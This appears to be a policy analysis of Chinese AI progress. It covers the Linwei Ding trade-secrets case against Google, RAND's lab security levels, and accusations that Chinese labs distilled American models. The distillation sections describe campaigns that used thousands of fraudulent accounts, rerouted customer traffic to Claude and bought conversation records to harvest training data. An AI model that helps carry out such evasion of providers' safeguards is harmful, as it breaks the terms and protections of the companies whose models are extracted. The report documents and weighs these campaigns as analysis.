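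The November rule will be the best test so far of how much Chinese labs' progress depends on their own methods. If it depends mainly on those methods, losing rented chips should slow the labs only a little. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told VOA that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, was already late when Reuters reported on it a week after the rule took effect. The rule can hardly have caused all of that delay, although one source thought the rule could push the release into 2027.

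Huawei's chips are the obvious replacement, and Zhipu and DeepSeek have a head start in using them. The chips have proven capable of running models, but Triolo says China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training. He calls 2027 a critical year for learning whether Huawei systems can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan expects Chinese models to fall further behind American ones in the near term, but Chinese AI to become harder to cut off later.

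## The Google trade-secrets case and the security of American labs

DeepSeek published much of its engineering, but Google keeps the equivalent knowledge secret. *United States v. Linwei Ding* is the criminal case against an engineer who copied a large amount of it while preparing to run a start-up in China. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. On August 20 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted him on the espionage counts but left the theft convictions in place. Both sides have appealed.

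### What Ding took

Ding went to college in Dalian, moved to California in 2010 and joined Google in 2019. His work on the chip clusters that train AI models gave him access to internal documents on Google's own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and on its systems of Nvidia chips. Between spring 2022 and spring 2023 he uploaded 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, to a personal cloud account, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The Wire China reports that prosecutors found 105 trade secrets in 2,425 of those pages. They sorted the secrets into seven categories and charged Ding with one count of theft and one of economic espionage per category.

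The secrets covered the design of Google's TPU and Nvidia-based systems, the software the chips use to communicate, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card that speeds up traffic between machines. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* describes the cluster management system as the "brain" of Google's data centres because it decides which tasks the hardware does and in what order.

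The uploads began in May 2022, the month Ding had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of a small Beijing company called Rongshu. In June Yuan offered to make him chief technology officer. After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, he and Yuan drew up a plan to buy many Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer that could train a large language model. They pitched it to several of China's best-known investment firms, but none invested. Ding left Rongshu in late April 2023, around the time his uploads stopped.

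He then incorporated his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, in October 2023 while still working for Google. It had two full-time employees and one part-time. In November he presented it in Beijing at an event run by MiraclePlus, an incubator that takes stakes in young companies. According to one of his slides, he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build computing platforms with tens of thousands of chips. A company document said that Zhisuan only had to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform and then adapt it to China. In December he downloaded the documents to his own computer, and less than two weeks later he resigned from Google.

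### Why the theft convictions stood and the espionage convictions fell

Both crimes come from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically. Economic espionage (section 1831) requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. The maximum penalties are 10 years in prison and $250,000 for each count of theft, and 15 years and $5 million for each count of espionage, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

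Ding had tried to get the espionage charges dismissed before the trial, and Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) describes why he failed. Under Judge Chhabria's broad interpretation of the espionage section, a foreign government need not have sponsored the theft, the thief need not have disclosed anything to it, and the benefit can be reputational, strategic or tactical. Chhabria let the charges go ahead because an internal memo at Ding's company described talks with public universities and city governments about using its services. But even then he called it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state rather than to benefit himself through an opportunity it was offering.

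At the trial, Ding's lawyers said the documents were personal notes he kept to remember his work. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) quotes their closing argument that he "never used them" and never transferred them or tried to sell them. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the documents to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them. But this is a weak defence to a theft charge, which depends on what a person intended when he took the secrets.

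The evidence of that intent was strong. Ding was talking to Rongshu when he made the first uploads and raising money for an AI supercomputer when he made the last. In August 2022 Yuan asked him to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal library. Ding suggested waiting until he was back in China, and added that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job. Chhabria upheld the theft convictions on June 29. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes his finding of "overwhelming evidence that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan".

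The espionage counts failed mainly because the uploads ended in April 2023, while the best evidence of Ding's interest in the Chinese state came from that autumn. Ding met Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, and officials of a government technology zone in Chongqing, and signed a cooperation agreement with a research institute at a university in Sichuan. He also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he would help China build computing infrastructure of an international standard. At a hearing in June, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October.

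Prosecutors answered that a reasonable jury could find Ding had planned to work with state bodies from as early as May 2022. They also argued that the download in December 2023, after he had met the state bodies, was part of the same continuing crime. Chhabria replied that the theft was complete by April, and that prosecutors had never told the jury the download was a theft.

Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage on August 20. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found that none of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to be affiliated with the government, and that nothing indicated Ding meant to give the secrets to an official. He found that by late 2023 Ding had at most "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Miller's *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*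 (2026) reports that Chhabria called it a rare trial in which the government won a conviction without enough evidence on one element of the crime.

The decision looks right on the evidence of timing. Its conclusion that an intent to sell to the Chinese government falls outside the law is less certain, since Chhabria had held in 2025 that a plan to provide services to government bodies was enough for a charge. A supercomputer built for a state-owned company would benefit that company even if Ding cared only about the money. The appeals court could disagree on intent, but it would still have to connect the plan to the months when Ding made the uploads.

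Prosecutors can prove economic espionage when a state-owned customer is involved from the start. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes the case of Walter Liew, who was convicted in 2014 of stealing a method of making titanium dioxide, a white pigment, and sentenced to 15 years. Companies in the state-owned Pangang Group allegedly used the method to design factories in China. Prosecutors charged Pangang companies in 2012, spent years fighting over whether they had properly served the summons, and then dropped the case for good without a trial.

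### The sentence, the appeals and the sanctions

Prosecutors wanted Ding to serve nearly six years in prison, according to Atkins's *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (2026). His lawyers asked for three months of home confinement so that he could keep caring for his eight-year-old son. The federal sentencing guidelines suggested between zero and six months, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The range was probably so low because the guidelines for theft depend heavily on the owner's financial loss, which is hard to prove when nobody has used or sold what was taken.

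On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day under twelve months in prison and two years of supervised release. He said that six months or less would not reflect how serious the crime was, and called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Twelve days earlier he had used the words "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026) takes to mean the theft. Perhaps he thought the copying was systematic but the plans for using the copied material were not. The sentence's length may also matter because, under American immigration law, a theft sentence of a year or more can count as an aggravated felony, which makes deportation much harder to fight. Ding, a Chinese citizen with permanent residence, already faces possible removal.

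Reports put Ding's restitution at a little over $189,000 but differ on the fine. Mint, drawing on the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, gives $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500. One figure probably has a zero too many or too few, and the court's written judgment would show which is correct. Both are far below the maximum of $250,000 per count.

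The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and Ding is appealing the theft convictions. The American Constitution forbids a second trial after an acquittal, so prosecutors usually cannot appeal one. They can appeal this one because the jury had already convicted Ding, so an appeals court could restore its verdict without a new trial.

The State Department acted against Ding's business contacts without waiting for the appeals. On October 19 it sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* explains that the government first used this law in February 2026, to reach people overseas whom American courts cannot. The law covers foreigners who knowingly take part in a significant theft of American trade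 secrets or benefit from one. Officials therefore did not need to show that Ding meant to help the Chinese government, which prosecutors had failed to prove.

The sanctions do little to Zhisuan, which Ding's lawyers say is defunct, but they could hurt MiraclePlus, which was founded by former Microsoft executive Lu Qi and has backed some of China's most promising start-ups. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that the measures may include freezing MiraclePlus's American assets and restricting its banking. The State Department says that MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a share. MiraclePlus denies investing and says it had no warning. The Wire China reports that Ding signed an agreement in November 2023 giving MiraclePlus 7%, so the dispute may be about whether MiraclePlus paid any money. China's commerce ministry promised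 "necessary measures" in response and said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

### What a start-up could have built

The trade secrets covered the computing infrastructure used to train AI models. The seven categories did not include model weights, training methods or data recipes, so Zhisuan could not have used the secrets to copy Google's Gemini models. It planned to sell a platform on which others could train their own models.

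The chip designs were probably the part least useful to a start-up. Google doesn't sell its TPUs, and turning a design into working chips takes a large engineering team, a lot of money and an advanced factory. Nvidia's chips were the realistic alternative, and the plan Ding and Yuan discussed in February 2023 called for A100s or H100s. The United States had restricted exports of such chips to China four months earlier.

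The software for coordinating thousands of chips was easier to reuse. Good documents on it could show an experienced team which problems appear at large scale and how Google chose to solve them, saving months of trial and error. But Google had built that software around its own chips, networks and data centres. One Chinese company gave this as a reason for turning Ding down, telling his recruiter that Google's systems were so specialised that Google employees might not adapt well elsewhere.

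Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, told the jury that it was "very implausible" that anybody could replicate Google's system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents. The defence chose him, and he may have gone too far in including parts of the system. The reaction of Sinovation Ventures, Lee Kai-fu's investment firm, is better evidence because the firm had no stake in the trial. It turned down Ding and Yuan in the spring of 2023 because their pitch left out many technical points and did not explain the implementation in enough depth to judge whether it was feasible. By then Ding had nearly finished uploading the 14,000 pages. He may have held back details from investors, but he had not been able to develop a convincing plan from the documents.

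A large company could have used the material much better. Huawei, for example, has its own chips, factories that will make them and many engineers who work on connecting them, and its software is a known weakness. Prosecutors never showed that Huawei or anyone else saw Ding's documents, but the case suggests that the danger of a theft depends as much on who receives the documents as on what they contain. It also shows how little use stolen documents are without tacit knowledge. Ding did have some tacit knowledge himself, and he was right that the law lets an engineer take general skill to a new employer.

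### How well the labs are guarded

Google discovered the theft only after a tip from outside the company. In early December 2023 its security staff called Ding after noticing that he had uploaded 66 files. He told a company investigator that he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material, and the investigator closed the case. At the end of the month someone outside Google told the company about the presentation in Beijing. Google cut off his access to its internal network within an hour and soon called in the FBI, which searched his house on January 6, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official, called Google's work against insider threats "horrific".

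That judgement is fair for the outcome, but detecting the uploads was hard. Google's software for tracking uploads and downloads records about six million events a day. Ding's 1,255 documents would account for roughly one in 1.7 million of a year's events. If a monitoring system wrongly flagged one harmless event in 10,000, investigators would have 600 false alarms to check every day. Companies can reduce that number by watching a smaller group of people or documents more closely, but they have to decide in advance what is worth protecting.

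RAND, an American policy research organisation, offered a way to measure such protection in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. It defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should be able to stop, and described the resources such an attacker might have:

| Level | Whom it should stop | Attacker's people, time and budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
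| 2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The step from level 3 to level 4 is especially important in state competition, because an intelligence service can combine hacking with insiders at the company and keep trying for years. RAND expected a lab to need help from the national security community to reach level 5.

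Ding was one insider with no known help from a state, the kind of threat level 3 is meant to stop. Google evidently did not protect these documents that well in 2022 and 2023. RAND designed the levels for weights, however, and Google may have guarded its weights more carefully. Weights are also easier to protect, because they are usually huge files that few employees ever need to copy, while engineers have to read design documents every day. A lab could therefore reach level 4 for its weights and still have its methods stolen.

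American law requires much less security than RAND recommends. A company can go to court over a stolen secret if it took reasonable measures to protect it. The jury and the judge found Google's measures sufficient on the theft counts, even though the defence argued that many employees and contractors could see the documents. Such cases give companies no reason to prepare for a foreign intelligence service.

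Little public information exists about the labs' current security. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece from the first half of 2025, said that an intruder had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and seen details of its AI systems' design. It also reported that some experts thought the commercial security products then available could not protect an internet-connected system from a state. Anthropic strengthened its protection of model weights in May 2025, but its published policy at the time excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company, which left level 4 and level 5 attackers largely out of scope. Both accounts are more than a year old and may well be out of date.

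Congress returned to the subject on July 21, 2026, when the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on threats to the United States 25 years after the September 11 attacks. Four former officials called for stronger defences against foreign spying, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security for George W. Bush, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at the companies that build frontier models. H.R. McMaster, Trump's national security adviser in his first term, said counterintelligence had fallen far behind the threat because the fight against terrorism had drawn away the people who tracked Chinese efforts to place spies in American companies.

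Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, said that the targets of spying now include many private companies. He also thought AI would help detect human spies, and criticised the Trump administration for letting more advanced chips go to China. Seth Jones, a former official at US Special Operations Command, added that many individual states are badly equipped to track Chinese spying.

Defense One's report gives no example of a Chinese agent inside a frontier lab. Its evidence of what China has taken consists of older thefts of military data and recent accusations that models were copied using their answers. A real case might be classified, and the former officials may well know more than they can say, but the public evidence for spies in the labs is weaker than the headline suggests.

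In recent orders on quantum computing, the White House told the FBI and the intelligence agencies to protect American research from foreign spies. It has also told national security agencies to help safeguard advanced AI, but according to Defense One it has not set up a comparable counterintelligence framework. The difference is odd, since the administration speaks of winning in AI much more often than in quantum computing. The Cipher Brief's article had already suggested modest first steps, including classified threat briefings for labs, regular guidance on protecting unreleased models, and a single federal agency to lead support for the industry's security. Labs could accept all of these without giving the government control over their research.

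### What tighter security would cost

Letting fewer people see a lab's methods is the most effective way to protect them, but it slows research. A researcher who cannot read about another team's failed experiment may repeat it. New staff take longer to become useful, and people who could have found a mistake never see it. Labs also compete for researchers who are used to talking freely, some of whom would rather work somewhere more open.

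As a rough calculation, suppose security rules slow a lab's progress by 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration. The lab would then lose 1.2 months of its lead each year. The earlier estimate was that stealing a method on its release day saves a rival about 5.5 months, so the rules would be worthwhile if they prevented one such theft about every four and a half years. Unreleased methods are worth more to a thief, so a lab probably does best to protect a small number of those very strictly and leave most other work open.

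The other major harm is to Chinese-born researchers, whom American labs employ in large numbers. The Justice Department has already treated links with China as a sign of danger. It began the China Initiative in 2018 to fight economic espionage, but in many cases against academics, prosecutors accused them only of hiding ties to Chinese institutions. The Biden administration ended the initiative in 2022, after most of those prosecutions had failed.

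Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, was one of those academics. Prosecutors accused him of defrauding NASA by concealing his ties to a Chinese university. His first trial ended without a verdict, and one juror called the case a "big giant nothing burger". The judge acquitted him in 2021, finding "no evidence that defendant had a scheme to defraud Nasa", according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*. CSET reports that an FBI agent had pressed Hu to spy for the United States. The agent gave the university a presentation meant to convince it of Hu's guilt, though he believed that Hu was not involved with the Chinese military.

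The Justice Department knew this history when it charged Ding, and its case against him was far stronger. He had copied secrets, hidden two companies from his employer and advertised Google's technology to investors. A prosecutor told the jury that it "is not a crime to want to help China succeed". Race still became an issue when Ding claimed that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury. Chhabria rejected the claim, according to a June report (Eslinger 2026, *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*).

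The useful warning signs in Ding's case were a second job, a company of his own and a large volume of copying, and a lab can look for these in every employee. His birthplace would have been useless to Google as a sign, since he shared it with many honest colleagues. A lab can also limit each person's access to what their work requires, which covers insiders of any nationality, including those whom a foreign government bribes or threatens. These checks take more resources than suspicion of one group because they apply to everyone.

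Suspicion can also send know-how abroad. In 2023 a colleague at Zhisuan compared Ding's hardships with those of Qian Xuesen, an aerospace engineer trained in the United States. American officials suspected Qian of communist sympathies, and he left for China in the 1950s, where he helped build the country's first satellite and its intercontinental missiles. Ding asked his colleague to drop the subject. The comparison flattered Ding, but Qian's case is still a good reason to be careful with such suspicions, because China gained his knowledge without needing anyone to steal documents.

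## Distillation: training Chinese models on American models' answers

Ding needed a job at Google to copy its documents, but distillation requires much less access. A developer only has to put questions to another company's model, save the answers and train its own model on them. Since February 2026, American companies and officials have accused most of the leading Chinese labs of doing this on an enormous scale. There is good evidence that distillation happened, but much less evidence of how much it helped the Chinese labs.

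### From a teacher's answer to a student's training

Google researchers developed the original technique, knowledge distillation, in 2015 for image and speech recognition. A small "student" model learns to copy the probabilities that a large "teacher" model assigns to each possible output. Suppose both models have to finish the sentence "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and everything else 2%, while the untrained student gives them 50%, 45% and 5%. Training adjusts the student to reduce

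loss = −Σ p(w) × ln q(w)

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for each word w and q(w) is the student's. The loss starts at about 0.75 and reaches its minimum, about 0.38, when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. By then the student has learned the right answer and also which wrong answer is the most tempting.

A competitor normally can't train on a commercial model's word probabilities, because the seller sends back only the chosen words. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "distillation" now usually refers more loosely to making training data with a stronger model. If that model answers "Canberra", the competitor trains its student model to write "Canberra". Over a very large number of answers, the average loss approaches what it would be with the probabilities,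 so volume can make up for some of the missing detail.

In a small project in November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used the examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Reuters found the project in a review of Chinese documents, reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (The Straits Times, November 2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to labs short of chips because they can reuse the answer to one expensive query.

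Most distillation is uncontroversial. Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and academics routinely use commercial models' answers in research. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, gave both examples in Senate testimony (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Olmo 3's developers also used large amounts of model-written data.

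Reasoning and coding answers are more useful for training than plain text because every lab already has roughly the same internet text, which mostly contains finished answers. The solution to a competition maths problem may be a single number, which teaches a student model almost nothing about how to find it, whereas two thousand words of working give it something to learn at every step. DeepSeek used about 800,000 worked examples to produce R1. With code, a developer can also run each program and automatically discard the ones that fail. Records of an AI agent at work are scarcer still, and they include what the model did after something went wrong. For these reasons American labs now hide most of their models' raw reasoning. Lambert thinks fear of distillation is probably why Google stopped showing Gemini's.

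A strong model can also mark another model's work or write exercises for it, and both are useful in reinforcement learning.

Distillation gives a rival much less than stolen weights, which are a finished model. A distiller must already have its own pretrained model, the chips to train it further and staff who can tell which answers are worth keeping. Unlike stolen code and documents, such as those in Ding's case, a model's answers don't show how a company builds its systems. A distiller also has to start again with each new model. Toner says distillation mainly helps with one part of the process, supplying training data, and stresses that it cannot "steal" a model wholesale.

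### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI began complaining privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and opened an investigation with Microsoft. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In a memo to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party on February 12, 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs, according to Bloomberg's account in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had developed code to automatically collect answers from OpenAI's models. The News reported that neither DeepSeek nor its parent company immediately responded.

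Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, a Shanghai lab, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges (each roughly one request and its reply) with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies had no permission to use it for any purpose. MiniMax accounted for almost four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before the lab had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

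The White House joined in on April 23, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models in a memo to the heads of federal departments and agencies. According to Asia Times, he also conceded that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", a point that later statements tend to leave out. On April 24 the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

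Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest known distillation campaign against its models, which ran from April 22 to June 5. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covered seven Chinese labs and gave the number of exchanges for five. The table below adds token estimates based on Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

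| Lab and period | Exchanges reported by Anthropic | Tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, to February 2026 | over 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot, to February 2026 | over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax, to February 2026 | over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 4 to 10 billion |
| Alibaba, May to July | over 151 million | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion |
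| Moonshot, May to July | over 23 million | 230 to 575 billion |
| Z.ai, 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 121 to 303 billion |

The other two labs were MiniMax and SenseTime. Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. If so, banning accounts will not completely stop distillation.

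On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, five of which also appear in Anthropic's report. The agencies wrote that distillation since late 2024 had formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. They judged that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that this wording is cautious, because a government can be aware of a campaign without directing it.

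The agencies also criticized DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million training cost for V3, which they said left out the cost of data acquired through distillation. They are right in principle, but the missing sum may be small. Nobody has published how much data DeepSeek collected before it trained V3. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek in the February report would contain at most about 3.8 billion tokens, which would cost under $60,000 at an assumed price of $15 per million. If DeepSeek did distil, it mainly saved the cost of developing the teacher model, which would not appear in anyone's accounts as the price of data.

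### What the accusers showed

In February, Anthropic explained why it blamed particular labs, citing network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. It said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched some of Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It also said the timing of MiniMax's activity fitted the lab's published product plans. Hacking investigations usually rely on these kinds of evidence, and several together can be convincing. But Anthropic did not publish logs, account lists or a sample of the exchanges for outsiders to check.

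The request volumes suggest automation. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly three million requests a day through some 3,500 accounts, an average of one request per account about every 100 seconds, day and night. But many ordinary software companies also send automated requests, so the evidence for distillation depends on the content of the requests.

Anthropic says that some of the traffic consisted of requests from Moonshot's own customers, which Moonshot secretly forwarded to Claude before passing off the replies as Kimi's. It counted almost 300,000 such requests over one ten-day period. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of them for training, but replies that were discarded after serving a customer did not train Kimi, so the totals overstate the amount of training data. The totals may also miss some training data, because Anthropic can count only the traffic it detects.

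According to Anthropic, one user who was probably linked to the Chinese military asked Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of one person, and the footage was forwarded to Claude. Requests from engineers building a case system for a Chinese police force reached Anthropic through DeepSeek. If this is accurate, the labs sent sensitive Chinese state data to an American company as a side effect of collecting American models' answers.

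The government and company accounts do not always match. CyberScoop reports that the agencies listed 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, that Moonshot had distilled for its Kimi K2 and K3 models. In its September report, Anthropic names only Opus, an older line of Claude models, when describing Moonshot's distillation. It describes only one lab, Z.ai, as trying to distil Fable, and Z.ai gave up. The agencies may have information from other companies or from intelligence sources, but they have not published evidence that would explain the discrepancy.

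Neither side has published a measurement of how much distillation helps. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can bring "significant uplift" with fewer exchanges than the labs collected, but it gives no scores. A useful test would be to train an open model with and without a known number of Claude's answers and report the gain. Anthropic apparently has such results, and publishing them would help its case more than another count of exchanges.

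### How much it helped

Lambert wrote his analysis in response to Anthropic's February figures. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter much, and they are less than a fifth of the number of worked examples used to train R1. He estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges together came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's set of worked examples had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thought a set ten times as large would be reasonable. Moonshot and MiniMax could therefore have meaningfully improved their post-training.

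Lambert gives three reasons to doubt that the effect was decisive. First, quantity is a crude measure, since researchers have often found that answers from a particular teacher unexpectedly make the student worse. Second, much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which a model must learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power, and another model's answers cannot replace them. Third, Chinese labs have excellent systems for this kind of training. He concludes that distillation is not a crucial factor in their post-training, and especially not one whose effect could easily be converted into months of lag.

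Part of that analysis is out of date. In July, DeepSeek sent 80 times as many requests in two weeks as Anthropic had attributed to it in February, so its use is no longer negligible. Alibaba's exchanges alone would amount to 75 to 190 times Olmo 3's set of examples. No lab would train on all of that, because in long coding sessions each request usually repeats the earlier conversation, and the labs also used Claude to grade answers and clean data. Even if only a tenth of Alibaba's tokens were usable, it would have 150 billion to 380 billion.

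Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute for labs that have money but can't buy enough chips. This seems only half right, because generating tokens takes little compute. With DeepSeek's latest software, one Huawei Ascend 950 generates about 6,800 tokens a second, so 100 of them could write 400 billion tokens in a week. A frontier-size model would run more slowly, but even at a tenth of the speed, 1,000 chips could write as much in the same time. Chinese labs can produce all the text they want, but they lack a teacher better than their own best model. Claude's answers are worth collecting because of the compute and know-how that went into it.

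Toner told the Senate on April 22 that there was "strong evidence" of distillation by Chinese companies and that it clearly helped them. She thought it unlikely to be "the sole—or even primary" reason they could follow American labs so closely. She considered other factors, legitimate and illegitimate, at least as important, and warned against making policy as if Chinese progress rested only on theft. Much larger counts of distillation came out that summer, after her testimony, but her argument depended less on the volume than on how many other things a lab needs.

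An unnamed American official took the opposite view in the November report by Reuters, saying Washington believes that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and listed engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes. The gap has narrowed on some measures, but most careful estimates for late 2026 put it close to its average since 2023.

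This stability is hard to reconcile with the view that distillation is very powerful. Anthropic reported more than eleven times as many exchanges in September as in February, yet the lag hardly changed. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. American labs, which have far more chips, might also have pulled away if Chinese labs had not been distilling. The Institute for Progress assumes this when it credits distillation with about six and a half months. Public evidence can't rule this out, but it doesn't support such a precise figure.

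The agencies inferred the importance of distillation largely from its scale. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* quotes their argument that the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns show distillation to be the "critical core" of the companies' work. But a lab may collect a lot of data because it is cheap, so the scale is better evidence that the data costs little than that it is valuable.

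Moonshot denies that distillation explains its progress. It told Chinese media that the improvements in Kimi K3 came from changes to the model's architecture, according to VOA. That could be true even if Moonshot had collected Claude's answers and found them of little use. OpenAI has separately linked people associated with Moonshot to an attempt to obtain the protected reasoning of OpenAI's models. Kimi K3's weights are public, so outsiders can check that the architecture changed, but the weights don't come with a list of the training data.

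Reuters' review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents is the broadest evidence from the Chinese side. It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents. The plans helped to train a smaller model to organise such work.

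These projects show how normal the practice is in China. They are weaker evidence about the frontier, because the researchers published them openly and mostly used older or cheaper American models to improve small ones. Reuters reports that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

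### The delay at Z.ai

If distillation matters a great deal, Chinese labs should slow down when American labs block it. The first sign of this came on November 26, in a Reuters report published by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and one person familiar with the matter said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason.

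This case is a poor test of the safeguards, because Washington's rule on rented chips took effect in the same month. The same person said Z.ai had hoped to finish training by the end of the year, so the model was still in training when the rule took effect, though the safeguards may have delayed it before then. The model also has roughly three trillion parameters (weights), and a model that size could run late for many reasons. The claim about safeguards rests on one anonymous source.

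Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that measures against distillation should affect some labs sooner than the chip rule, because they affect the post-training of intermediate releases, while the chip rule should affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. Z.ai's record so far fits this only partly. Its flagship is delayed, but on November 23 it still released an intermediate model, GLM-5.4, which is based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. GLM-5.4 might have been better or earlier with more American answers, but the safeguards did not stop its release. Upgrades from several Chinese labs over the next few months would be much better evidence than one late model.

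### What the law can reach

Reuters states that distillation is not illegal. What it most clearly breaches is contract. OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. American labs have had such terms for years. Lambert recalls that American academics and small developers used to worry about them, but that no lab took action against any small model builder. The terms are also hard to enforce against a company in Beijing that signed up under a false name.

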